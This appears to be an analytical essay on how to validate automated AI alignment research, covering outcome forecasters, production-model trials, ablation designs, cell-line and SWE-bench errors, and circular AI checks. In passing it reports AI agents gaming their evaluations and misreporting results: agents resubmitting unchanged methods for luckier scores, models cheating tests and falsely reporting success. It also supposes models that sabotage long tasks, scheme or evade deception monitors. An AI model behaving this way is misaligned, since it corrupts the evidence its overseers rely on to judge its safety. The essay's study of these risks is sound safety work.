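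Forecasts improve a great deal when the forecaster has seen the results of similar experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models ranked untested ideas, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true ranking and 1 means a perfect match. Adding records of past experiments raised the average from 0.51 to 0.77 across five research settings. Among 13 models compared in one setting, the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Longer reasoning helped much less. But the low cost of these forecasts leaves out the cost of the experiments behind the records. The full set of 2,653 records took 171,862 GPU-hours to produce, or about $344,000 at $2 an hour.

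### How many results it takes to test a forecaster

Before relying on a forecaster, a laboratory has to grade it on resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known. Suppose the laboratory would use a forecaster who is right 70% of the time, but not one who is right only 60% of the time. It tests whether the forecaster's accuracy differs from 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a forecaster whose accuracy is really 70%. The number of resolved questions it needs is:

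n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 180

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and the square roots reflect how much luck affects the score. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 65% would take about 700 questions. To compare two forecasters of unknown accuracy, the laboratory would need about 350 questions for each if they answered different questions.

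The time needed to get 180 results depends on the experiments. If each were a 30-minute training run, like those in Chen and colleagues' main experiment, they would take 90 GPU-hours, which a company could easily finish in a day. Each unpublished idea in Wen and colleagues' 2025 study took researchers an average of 103 hours to carry out. At that rate, 180 results would take one person about nine years of full-time work. At SCORE's pace, 180 replications would take almost four years.

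Once the laboratory has tested a forecaster, it can apply it to any number of similar claims with little extra work. This increases validation capacity but leaves a lot of doubt about each claim. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 claims are false and that the forecaster correctly judges 70% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. It endorses 490 true claims and 90 false ones, so an endorsed claim is 84% likely to be true, up from 70% before the forecast. Half of the 420 claims it rejects are true. The laboratory would also have to test the forecaster again when its underlying model or the kind of claim changed. In a fast takeoff, either could change before 180 slow questions had resolved.

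Most forecasts are never checked against a result. *Replication Markets* (2020) explains that a market can pay out only on replications that somebody attempts, and that a single replication is only a proxy for the truth. SCORE completed replications for only about 4% of the papers it sampled.

Finished research can be hard to use for grading too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI models write 14,103 questions from the advance plans of 39 studies. Only 1,459 passed all the checks, mainly because most questions did not match a single number in the finished paper. On the 862 questions from the most recent papers, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error almost 40% lower than predicting the average effect in the other papers. An AI company could avoid much of the loss of questions by having its agents specify each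 measurement before the experiment and report it afterwards.

AI research also has many results that are already public. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Researchers can use such data to train and grade forecasters with few resources on the kinds of questions that leaderboards cover.

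### Quick questions and important ones

Questions that resolve within a day are mostly about small models and automatic scores. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify. A safety assessment also depends on how large models behave over months of use and in situations too dangerous to create as a test. Some questions about this behavior resolve too late to help, and others never resolve. A forecaster might predict sycophancy scores very well but predict poorly whether a model will deceive people when it has something to gain.

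Skill transfers to some extent between research settings. Wang and colleagues also tested models in settings from which the models had no records, and records from other settings raised the average ranking score from 0.63 to 0.73. But all of these experiments involved training small language models from scratch, so the transfer was between similar problems. A laboratory could check for wider transfer by training a forecaster on quick results and grading it on slow ones, if it had enough slow results.

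The available results may also leave out the cases that matter most. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict what a program will output, keeps failed runs in the training data. A predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important to catch. A predictor of alignment experiments would have the same problem if the laboratory kept only its successful ones.

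### Using forecasts to choose slow experiments

A forecaster can be useful without being accurate enough to validate a claim. Chen and colleagues propose research outcome forecasters to predict which alignment methods deserve a long and expensive test. They worry that alignment might otherwise improve more slowly than capabilities, because studying failures that take days to appear requires many long runs. They also suggest predicting when to stop an experiment early and which quick measurements indicate results that take longer to get.

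Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas work and that a company can test only 20. If it chooses at random, it will find two that work, on average. A forecaster who is right about 70% of the good ideas and 70% of the bad ones would recommend 34, of which seven work. Testing 20 of those 34 would find about four that work, twice as many as choosing at random.

Experiments with research agents have shown smaller gains. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a model that predicted which of the agent's candidate solutions were most promising. With the model, the agent took about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours without it.

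The forecaster may filter out unexpected findings. In the example, three working ideas never reach the shortlist, and these are probably the ones that looked least plausible. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for a change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse, and it proposed a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop in performance, but the change substantially improved it. A company that tested only the recommended ideas would have missed this improvement.

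All five models also underestimated the largest changes. When performance improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. A forecaster with incomplete information should avoid extreme predictions, and Opus 5.5's forecasts were not too conservative, since the reported figures imply that actual changes averaged about 80% of the size it predicted. But a breakthrough would still look like an ordinary improvement in such forecasts.

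Unusual ideas are sometimes worth testing. In two additional runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy. A forecaster trained on past results might have rejected both winning methods.

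Filtering can also reinforce itself, because a company that tests only the recommended ideas will train its next forecaster on their results alone. Agents' ideas are already fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the agents' solutions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Testing a few rejected ideas at random would show how often the forecaster missed good ones, but it would require some of the slow experiments that the forecaster was meant to avoid.

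Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results only modestly change what people already expected. In alignment, the most important surprise may be that a trusted safeguard has stopped working. Testing a safeguard can be worthwhile even when everyone expects it to pass, because a company that skips the test may discover the failure only after releasing the model.

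## Downstream tests in production models and in materials science

A laboratory can find out whether forecasts hold for production models only by trying some methods in those models. Anthropic has published two such trials. In April 2026, it reported trying a method that its agents had developed on small models, and in August it reported having an agent work directly on a production-grade model. Neither trial extended to public use, so they cover only the early part of a downstream test.

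### Two trials on Claude models

For the April trial, Wen and colleagues tested one of their agents' better methods for training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to help estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then corrects the doubtful labels. On small models, it had recovered 78% of the performance gap. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with data on which chat replies people find helpful, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but another had recovered 97% of the gap, and its effect on a production model is still unknown.

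Wen and colleagues explain that the strong model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw those preferences out because they asked only for a one-letter answer and never let the model reason first. Anthropic adds that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. If the question format was at fault, a better format might make the method work, but if the method depended on a peculiarity of the small models, it would not. One failed trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

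In the August trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods, which kept each attempt cheap. It had to reduce ten failures at once, as scored by a Petri audit. The researchers rejected solutions that made any of these failures significantly worse, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested.

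In about 60 hours, the agent tried over 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the early model and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. The comparison favours the agent, because production training presumably has to cover many behaviours that the audit didn't score.

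The 65% also excludes failures that the experiment did not measure. Anthropic gives political bias as an example, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. The checks on the model's abilities covered only a few areas, so the training may have damaged others. As with the methods for small models, nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning. The Petri audit was not an independent test, because the agent was optimising the audit's score.

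Audits of this size can also miss rare failures. In Chen and colleagues' related runs on open models, each audit had 548 conversations. If a failure occurs in one in 1,000 such conversations, an audit has a 58% chance of never encountering it.

### Separating the effects of combined methods

Trials like these are scarce partly because a company has few production models to try methods on. Suppose it releases six a year and uses 20 alignment methods in each. A team of agents can score about 150 methods in two days, but public use gives the company only six outcomes a year. Each outcome reflects all 20 methods, along with the training data, the safety filters and anything else that changed since the last model.

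Suppose the company then shelves one of the six models because it sometimes exceeds its instructions in internal tests. The company can act on this result immediately, but the result applies to the whole model. A researcher who contributed one training method can't tell from it whether the method failed, made no difference or prevented something worse. A successful release is just as hard to interpret, since it could be due to one good method even if the other 19 were useless.

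The simplest way to find out what a method contributes is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of k methods takes k + 1 runs, including one with all of them. But the results can mislead when methods overlap. In the invented sycophancy example, suppose the model gives way in 40% of conversations with neither of two methods, 20% with either one alone, and 15% with both. Removing one method from the pair raises the rate by only five percentage points, so each seems to contribute little, although removing both would raise it by 25.

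A company could avoid this mistake by testing every combination, but k methods have 2ᵏ combinations. Seven methods would take 128 runs, and 20 would take more than a million.

Statisticians often compromise by running a planned selection of the combinations, called a fractional factorial design. Three methods, A, B and C, need only four runs. Suppose the results are:

| Methods used | Conversations in which the model gives way |
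|---|---|
| A only | 30% |
| B only | 32% |
| C only | 38% |
| A, B and C | 20% |

The effect of A is the average of the runs that included it minus the average of those that did not:

(30 + 20)/2 − (32 + 38)/2 = −10 percentage points

The same calculation gives −8 points for B and −2 for C.

Leaving out one method at a time would also take four runs here, but each comparison would use only two of them. The planned design uses all four for every method, which averages out more of the random variation. With seven methods and eight runs, it halves the random error in each estimate. A company leaving out one method at a time would need 32 runs to match that precision, if it repeated every version equally often. But the planned design assumes the methods work independently. If B and C were unusually effective together, A would look more effective than it is.

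Comparing methods that act early in training is prohibitively expensive. Eight frontier-scale training runs would cost about $1.7 billion at the $216 million per run assumed earlier. Methods that act late are much cheaper to compare, because every version can start from the same saved copy of the model. The agent in the August trial averaged about one solution every 72 minutes. At that pace, eight versions would take about 10 hours, and all 128 combinations of seven methods would take less than a week. Methods that need more than a few thousand training examples would take longer.

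Attribution is harder when the outcome comes from public use, because the company has to give different versions to different users. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and a method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 4.7 million conversations with each version and a monitor that could find the roughly 70 failures across both. A large company has enough conversations for this, but if the failure could do serious harm, the company can't responsibly release the worse version just to make the comparison.

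Even on small models, researchers rarely do enough runs to settle such questions. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their agents' working environment one at a time. Without the forum where agents shared results, the best method against sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. But they ran each version only once, and repeating a version could change the score by more than this difference, so they call the result suggestive.

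They also restricted the training methods. When agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, their best method closed 6.0% of the gap with public data and 4.5% when they could generate data. When agents could both generate data and use self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from a frozen copy of itself, their best method closed 18.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that generated data helps only when the training method can exploit it. Testing this would also require a run that combined public data with self-distillation, which they did not try.

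### Failures that take days to appear

Saved models and parallel runs save little time if the failure is slow to appear. This is why Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will fall behind capabilities research, though they don't expect alignment research to stop. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas only because each was quick to train and score. That won't be possible for failures that appear only in agentic work, when a model acts by itself for days.

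Suppose a model sabotages its work in 1% of three-day tasks. A researcher would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. That is 21,600 hours of agent work, or about $86,000 at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues' agents cost. The runs can all happen at once, but the researcher still has to wait three days. If a team of five agents tested 150 methods this way, five at a time, the search would take 90 days instead of two and cost about $13 million.

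Capabilities researchers also have to wait for long tasks to finish, but they learn more from each run. They would need about 390 runs of each version of a model for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in its success rate from 50% to 60%. Alignment researchers would need about 4,700 runs of each version for the same chance of detecting that a method had halved a 1% rate of sabotage.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by designing situations that provoke the failure, as Petri does in conversations. This works best for failures they already know about. They still have to show that a model which behaves well in these situations also behaves well in ordinary long tasks.

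### Predicted crystals and the attempt to make them

Materials scientists have a much larger backlog of untested results. They use computers to predict which crystals would be stable, meaning that a crystal could not lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. The downstream test of a prediction is to try to make the crystal.

GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, greatly expanded the list of predicted materials. Its neural networks selected promising candidates, and a standard quantum-mechanical calculation checked them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. After the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the final list. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

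The 736 matches show that some predictions were right, but they don't give a success rate. They equal only about 0.2% of the final list, and nobody had tried to make most of the rest. Researchers also publish fewer of their failed attempts than of their successes, so a database of known crystals can confirm a prediction much more easily than it can refute one.

Researchers in Berkeley built a robotic laboratory, A-Lab, to help synthesis catch up with prediction. Chemistry World reports that it performed 21 experiments a day for 17 days and was said to have produced 41 new compounds from 58 targets. At that pace, trying every material on GNoME's final list would take one such laboratory about 300 years, or 100 of them about three years.

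#### The dispute over A-Lab

The test required identifying each powder as well as making it. A-Lab left the identification to an algorithm that interpreted how the powder scattered X-rays. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human intervention, and concluded that none was new.

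About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The predictions had given each element its own positions, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound looked like a new compound. Leeman and colleagues blamed both the predictions, which ignored disorder, and the automated X-ray analysis, which they considered unreliable.

The A-Lab researchers then reanalysed their data by hand. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 36 successes from 57 targets. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

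The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because A-Lab's successes included partly disordered versions of a target. By that standard, A-Lab usually made its target, but this does not show that it discovered any new materials.

The robots finished in 17 days, but the critique appeared about three months after the original paper, and the correction more than two years after it, in 2026. Some of the delay may have been avoidable. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automated search that took a few seconds to find close matches for all 43 products in a database of known crystals. A close match doesn't prove that two compounds are the same, but the researchers could have used the matches to identify which claims of novelty needed rechecking.

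The same problem arose with MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to make a compound MatterGen had predicted, they got a disordered compound that was already known.

#### More recent tests

Most predicted materials remain untested, and *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) warns that many may not be stable in practice. In one of the few broad tests, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so:

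| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Formed a predicted stable structure | 6 |
| Formed a different ordered structure | 2 |
| Formed a disordered version of the prediction | 10 |
| Formed mainly another disordered structure | 1 |
| Separated into several compounds | 11 |
| Did not form as predicted, product unclear | 4 |

Only three of the six successes were clearly new compounds. Two were already known, and the third closely resembled a known compound. The researchers had tried to exclude known compounds in advance, mainly using the databases, but found the earlier reports only in a more thorough search afterwards. They also used only one method, melting the ingredients with an electric arc, because it is fast and cheap. A compound that failed to form might still form by another method, just as the label-correcting method might still work on Claude Sonnet 4 with a better way of asking for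 preferences.

Success rates vary widely between kinds of material. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project on one well-understood chemical family, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected. In another project, on sulphides and selenides, none of the 15 predicted compounds did. A laboratory that applied an average success rate to every prediction would therefore trust some groups far too much and others too little.

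Even a new compound that forms as predicted may have no use. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were new, credible and useful all at once. Similarly, an alignment method can lower a failure rate in a small model but be impractical in a production model, where it also has to work with the company's other methods.

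Alignment researchers have some advantages over chemists, since they can copy a model and rerun an experiment without buying more equipment. But chemists can test each compound separately, while a production model combines many methods. A failed synthesis also usually does no harm, while some failures of a production model would be dangerous.

A few downstream tests can still help researchers make better use of a large backlog. A model that needs only the chemical formula predicted a probability of disorder above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions, and 20% or less for the three clearly new compounds. Chemists could easily apply this filter to every entry in a database, although it would not have caught most of the compounds that separated into several others. The April trial suggests a similar filter for alignment. Before applying the label-correcting method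 to another large model, a company could measure whether the model's preferences are strong enough for the method to use.

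## How errors spread from unvalidated results

Most alignment claims will never get a downstream test, but other researchers may still build on them. How much damage a false claim does then depends on how later conclusions use it. Suppose that a conclusion needs ten earlier claims, each 95% likely to be true, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

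If a conclusion depends on twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. Even with only ten claims, each would need to be about 99.5% likely for a company to be 95% sure of them all. If one claim failed, the conclusion might still be true, but the company would have lost its reason for believing it.

Researchers can protect a conclusion by supporting each of its ten steps with two claims, either of which is enough. How much this helps depends on whether the two claims tend to fail together:

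| Support for each of the ten steps | Chance that every step holds |
|---|---|
| One claim, with independent errors | 60% |
| Two claims, with independent errors | 98% |
| Two claims, with a 2% chance of a fault that makes both false | 81% |
| Two claims that always fail together | 60% |

Correlated errors can make a conclusion more likely to hold. If the conclusion needs ten claims that are each 95% likely to be true, it holds with 95% probability when the claims can only fail together, compared with about 60% when they fail independently. But researchers usually want several lines of evidence for a model's safety so that the case survives if one of them fails, and correlated errors remove that protection.

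### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that an invalid finding does little harm if everyone ignores it but a great deal if a field builds on it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) models how a field comes to accept a claim so firmly that people stop testing it. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs correctly on the published results but make no allowance for the unpublished ones.

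Suppose a test wrongly supports a false claim 5% of the time and wrongly fails to support a true one 40% of the time. A published positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 (0.60/0.05), and a negative one divides them by about 2.4 (0.95/0.40). On average, 100 tests of a false claim give five positive results and 95 negative ones. If researchers publish all the positive results but only 10% of the negative ones, readers see five positives and about ten negatives, and the odds rise roughly 67-fold. If they publish 20% of the negatives, the odds fall roughly 55-fold. Nissen and colleagues find that, with these error rates and a strict standard of evidence, a false claim will probably become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

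Real publication rates can be lower than that. In one set of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, researchers published 37 of 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative studies as negative.

Demanding more evidence may not help. When the false-positive rate was 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results were published, a stricter standard of evidence made false claims more likely to be accepted, because each new publication tended to make readers more confident in the false claim. Some false claims also become accepted, even when researchers publish every result, if readers think the false-positive rate is 5% when it is really 25%. Automated researchers could easily cause readers to underestimate the rate in this way. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the most common form of cheating was to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier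 score.

In the model, false claims were accepted less often when negative results became easier to publish as a claim neared acceptance. An AI company can go further by having its system record every failed run, which takes almost no effort. However, the model assumes that people keep testing the claim and that their tests' errors are independent. Agents may build on a claim in a backlog before anyone has tested it.

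### The literature on misidentified cells

Biologists have kept basing research on faulty material even after colleagues exposed the faults. Many of their experiments use cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing and share. The first human line, HeLa, came from a cervical cancer in 1951 and has since taken over many other cultures, which kept their old labels. Stanley Gartler reported in 1967 that this had happened to 18 lines. According to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, he met with disbelief and resentment.

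Fifty years later, Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for articles that used any of 451 misidentified lines with no known authentic stock. They found 32,755, which other researchers had cited more than 500,000 times. The articles made up just under 0.8% of the literature on cells, but the papers citing them made up roughly 10%. Many of these papers may still be right, since some experiments work with almost any cell and researchers cite articles for many reasons. Up to a tenth of the 32,755 may also be false hits.

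Three randomly chosen cases show how little a correction can achieve:

| Cell line | What the cells really were | Articles found | Articles after the exposure | Awareness of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31, supposedly prostate cancer | PC-3, another prostate cancer line | 56 | 22 | 2 of the 22 |
| JCA-1, supposedly prostate cancer | Bladder cancer | 64 | 18 | 3 of the 18 |
| Four lines supposedly from the thymus | Liver cancer | 69 | 43 | None of the 13 latest articles to use the cells |

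One group repeated its ALVA-31 experiments on PC-3 cells to check whether the effect was peculiar to one cell type. The two lines were the same cells, so repeating the experiments couldn't show this. Similarly, *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* found that six established lines for one rare cancer were all misidentified. Three of them were HeLa, so a researcher who got the same result in those three would have repeated the test on the same cells.

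Checks before publication catch some of these errors. *Cell line authentication* reports on 747 manuscripts submitted over three years, with data on 4,138 human cell lines. About 65% of the submissions lacked valid proof of the cells' identity, and the checks found 216 misidentified lines. The genetic test now standard in biology was introduced in 2001, but the yearly number of articles on misidentified cells did not fall afterward.

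### A benchmark with faulty tests

AI researchers relied on a faulty benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for about 18 months. It consists of 500 software problems for a model to fix, and automated tests check the model's code. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem, and developers adopted it as a standard measure for new models. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were invalid. They extrapolated from 40 problems that none of the top five systems could solve, 14 of which they judged invalid.

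OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models could not reliably solve. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. The most common fault was a test that required a detail not given in the problem, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct code.

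The same fault mattered more as models improved. GPT-4o scored 33% and failed about 335 problems, so the 82 faulty ones could explain at most a quarter of its failures. By early 2026, the best score was 80.9%, which left about 95 failures, and the faulty problems could have accounted for most of them.

Scores could also be too high. OpenAI found that every model it tested could recall some of the problems or their solutions from training. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the original software to review code that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected much of it. There is no reason to expect errors in opposite directions to cancel out.

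OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The replacement shared a source of error with the original because both took their tests from software projects, whose developers had written them to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

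Corrections reached other users gradually. By September 2026, Epoch AI had labeled its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed", but the page's description still gave the earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. Such errors could also affect safety, because OpenAI uses these kinds of measurements when deciding on model releases and acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

### Why automated research may hide its errors better

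Engineers could recognise the faults in SWE-bench Verified once they looked closely. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research will contain errors that are harder to see, even if no agent sabotages the work. Their argument requires only that some tasks be fuzzy and that people make systematic mistakes when judging them. The agents will then learn from flawed feedback, and the same people will review the results.

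When agents are trained for approval, the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are false. Of these, 200 have obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 100 have subtle flaws, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers reject 210 false claims and pass 90. If training then eliminates nine tenths of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones, reviewers reject 39 false claims and pass 81. Rejections have fallen by about four fifths, but the number of errors that get through has fallen by only a tenth.

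Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model being examined. A reviewer might spot that, but models can also detect who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to notice.

Because AI agents share weights and training data, their errors are more alike than those of different people. This affects AI reviewers as well as AI researchers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes.

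People who review more work in the same time will catch fewer mistakes, and a safety assessment that draws on thousands of results is more likely to contain hidden connections among them. A solution for very capable models may also rest on concepts that people cannot follow. Reviewers could then check whether its predictions come true in safe tests, but not whether its reasoning is sound.

The dependence calculation matters most once agents design measurements as well as methods. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a hidden flaw in a measurement would pass into every later result that agents produced by optimising for that measurement. Splitting the work among many teams would not help if they all used the same measurement.

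Nobody has yet shown that automated alignment research contains more undetected errors than human research on the same questions. Bowkis and colleagues do cite signs of trouble in current models. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures don't show how many subtler errors go undetected. The point about approval seems the strongest of the five, because it follows from how developers train the agents. The point about shared weights is weaker if a company can use models that differ enough from one another.

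### Correct results, overconfident assessment

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. All ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave, so if the theory is wrong, all the evidence loses its value.

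A calculation shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose that an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, and that each paper reports a result twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. Treating the ten papers as independent divides the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

0.25 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00024, or a probability of about 0.02%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests as easily as a safe one. The odds become:

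0.25 × (0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025, or a probability of about 2.5%

The risk is about a hundred times higher than the assessor believed, although every paper reported its experiment accurately. Ninety more papers that relied on the same theory would hardly lower the risk. Testing the theory would help much more. If tests reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 0.3%.

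Assessors can represent such connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain claims and assigns probabilities to the links. Bowkis and colleagues mention this method from existing safety engineering, but it works only for connections that somebody has identified. They also consider asking an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would simplify the network but make the assessment depend on the agent's judgement of what mattered.

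### When iteration corrects errors

Every science contains errors, but later work can correct them. People build on a false claim, something goes wrong, and they trace the fault. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this has worked well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology.

Correction seems to depend on whether an error causes a visible problem. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified because progress on it had slowed. Biologists often had no such warning, since an experiment on the wrong cells still produces data that may look reasonable. Even mathematical errors can last if they cause no trouble. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a widely used result in quantum information theory that was published in 2010. Nobody found the gap in its proof for thirteen years. A new proof has since shown that the lemma holds, but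 nobody could have known that from the original argument.

A false claim that a method reduces sycophancy will probably be discovered when somebody applies the method and sees little improvement. A false claim that a monitor detects deception may go unnoticed, because when the monitor reports nothing, a company using it can't tell from the monitor's record whether the model is honest or the monitor missed the deception. The company can test the monitor on planted cases of deception, but these may be easier to detect than real ones.

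Errors also have to be corrected quickly. OpenAI took about 18 months to report the faults in SWE-bench Verified. If a faulty claim went uncorrected for that long while agents' output doubled every four months, as in the worked example, agents would be producing about 23 times as many claims per day by the time it was corrected, and many of the new claims might depend on it.

The optimist's view therefore holds for many claims, perhaps most. But iteration is least reliable for claims about whether a dangerous failure would be noticed, and those claims are among the most important in a safety assessment.

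### Withdrawing a claim and what depends on it

Agents can sometimes repair their own work quickly. In a project at Purdue, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents calculated lower bounds (values that no solution can go below) for 289 standard optimisation problems. Each bound came with a certificate, a file of evidence that a separate program could check. The agents first claimed certified bounds for 269 problems.

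A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. It had not enforced some of the mathematical conditions, and some supposedly exact calculations were off by up to about 2 parts in 10 billion. The agents repaired the program, reran it on every stored certificate and withdrew the original claim. Only 188 bounds passed, and a new round of calculations then certified 203.

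The audit showed that the evidence for many of the bounds was inadequate, though it did not show that any bound was false. Inadequate evidence would matter just as much as a false bound to somebody who had to rely on these results. The repair doesn't prove that the new checking program is sound, but the agents kept the old records, so anyone who finds another fault can repeat the process.

Biologists had nothing like this. Horbach and Halffman could not count the affected articles exactly, because many do not name the cell line in the title, abstract or keywords. They proposed making cell line names searchable, keeping a full history of each line's origin and tests, and attaching notices to affected articles. A notice would state what the cells really were, and expert readers could judge the consequences. Retracting all the affected articles would waste valid data and punish people for honest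 mistakes.

An AI company could keep such records for every claim from the start. Each claim would need a permanent identifier and a list of the exact model, data, benchmark and checking program behind it. It would also need a list of the earlier claims it relied on, with a note on whether each was essential or only one of several supports. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend presenting agents' work as separate claims, each with the checks done on it and whatever remains unchecked. Much of the record-keeping could be automated, because the agents' logs already show which files and programs they used.

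Suppose someone finds training data among the test conversations in the invented sycophancy example. A search of the records would find every claim that used those conversations, then every claim that relied on one of those. If three later claims rely on each claim, an error in one claim puts 120 later claims in doubt after four rounds. But if only one in three of these links is essential, only about four claims would lose support they need. Agents could rerun the experiments for those four first, with clean conversations.

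The system would also have to stop people and agents from using a withdrawn claim. Only two of the 22 later articles on ALVA-31 mentioned the problem, although the correction was public. A company can make its agents check each claim's status before relying on it, which no journal can make its readers do.

Such records cannot include assumptions that nobody noticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that dependence can change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every result that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time. A company could find those results quickly only if its researchers had already recorded the assumption, even though it seemed obvious.

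## Which checks can be automated without circularity

Good records let a company find every result that depends on a bad claim, but only after someone discovers that the claim is bad. With thousands of claims a month, AI will have to do much of the checking, and the company will have to decide which AI verdicts to believe. A check is circular when the reason for believing its verdict depends on the claim under test, or on another untested claim that would probably be false if the first were.

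Suppose a company trains two models in the same way and asks the second to judge the safety argument for the first. The second model's approval is weak evidence unless that model is honest, and the company's only reason to believe it is honest is the training methods the company is trying to evaluate. If those methods produce dishonest models, the second model may well approve the argument anyway.

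A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem. It rejects an invalid step whether the prover made an honest mistake or tried to cheat. Its core is small enough for people to audit and works the same way for every prover, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

Correlated errors are a separate problem from circularity. They weaken a check, but a company can measure by how much and allow for it. If the check is circular, the company has no independent way to find out how weak it is.

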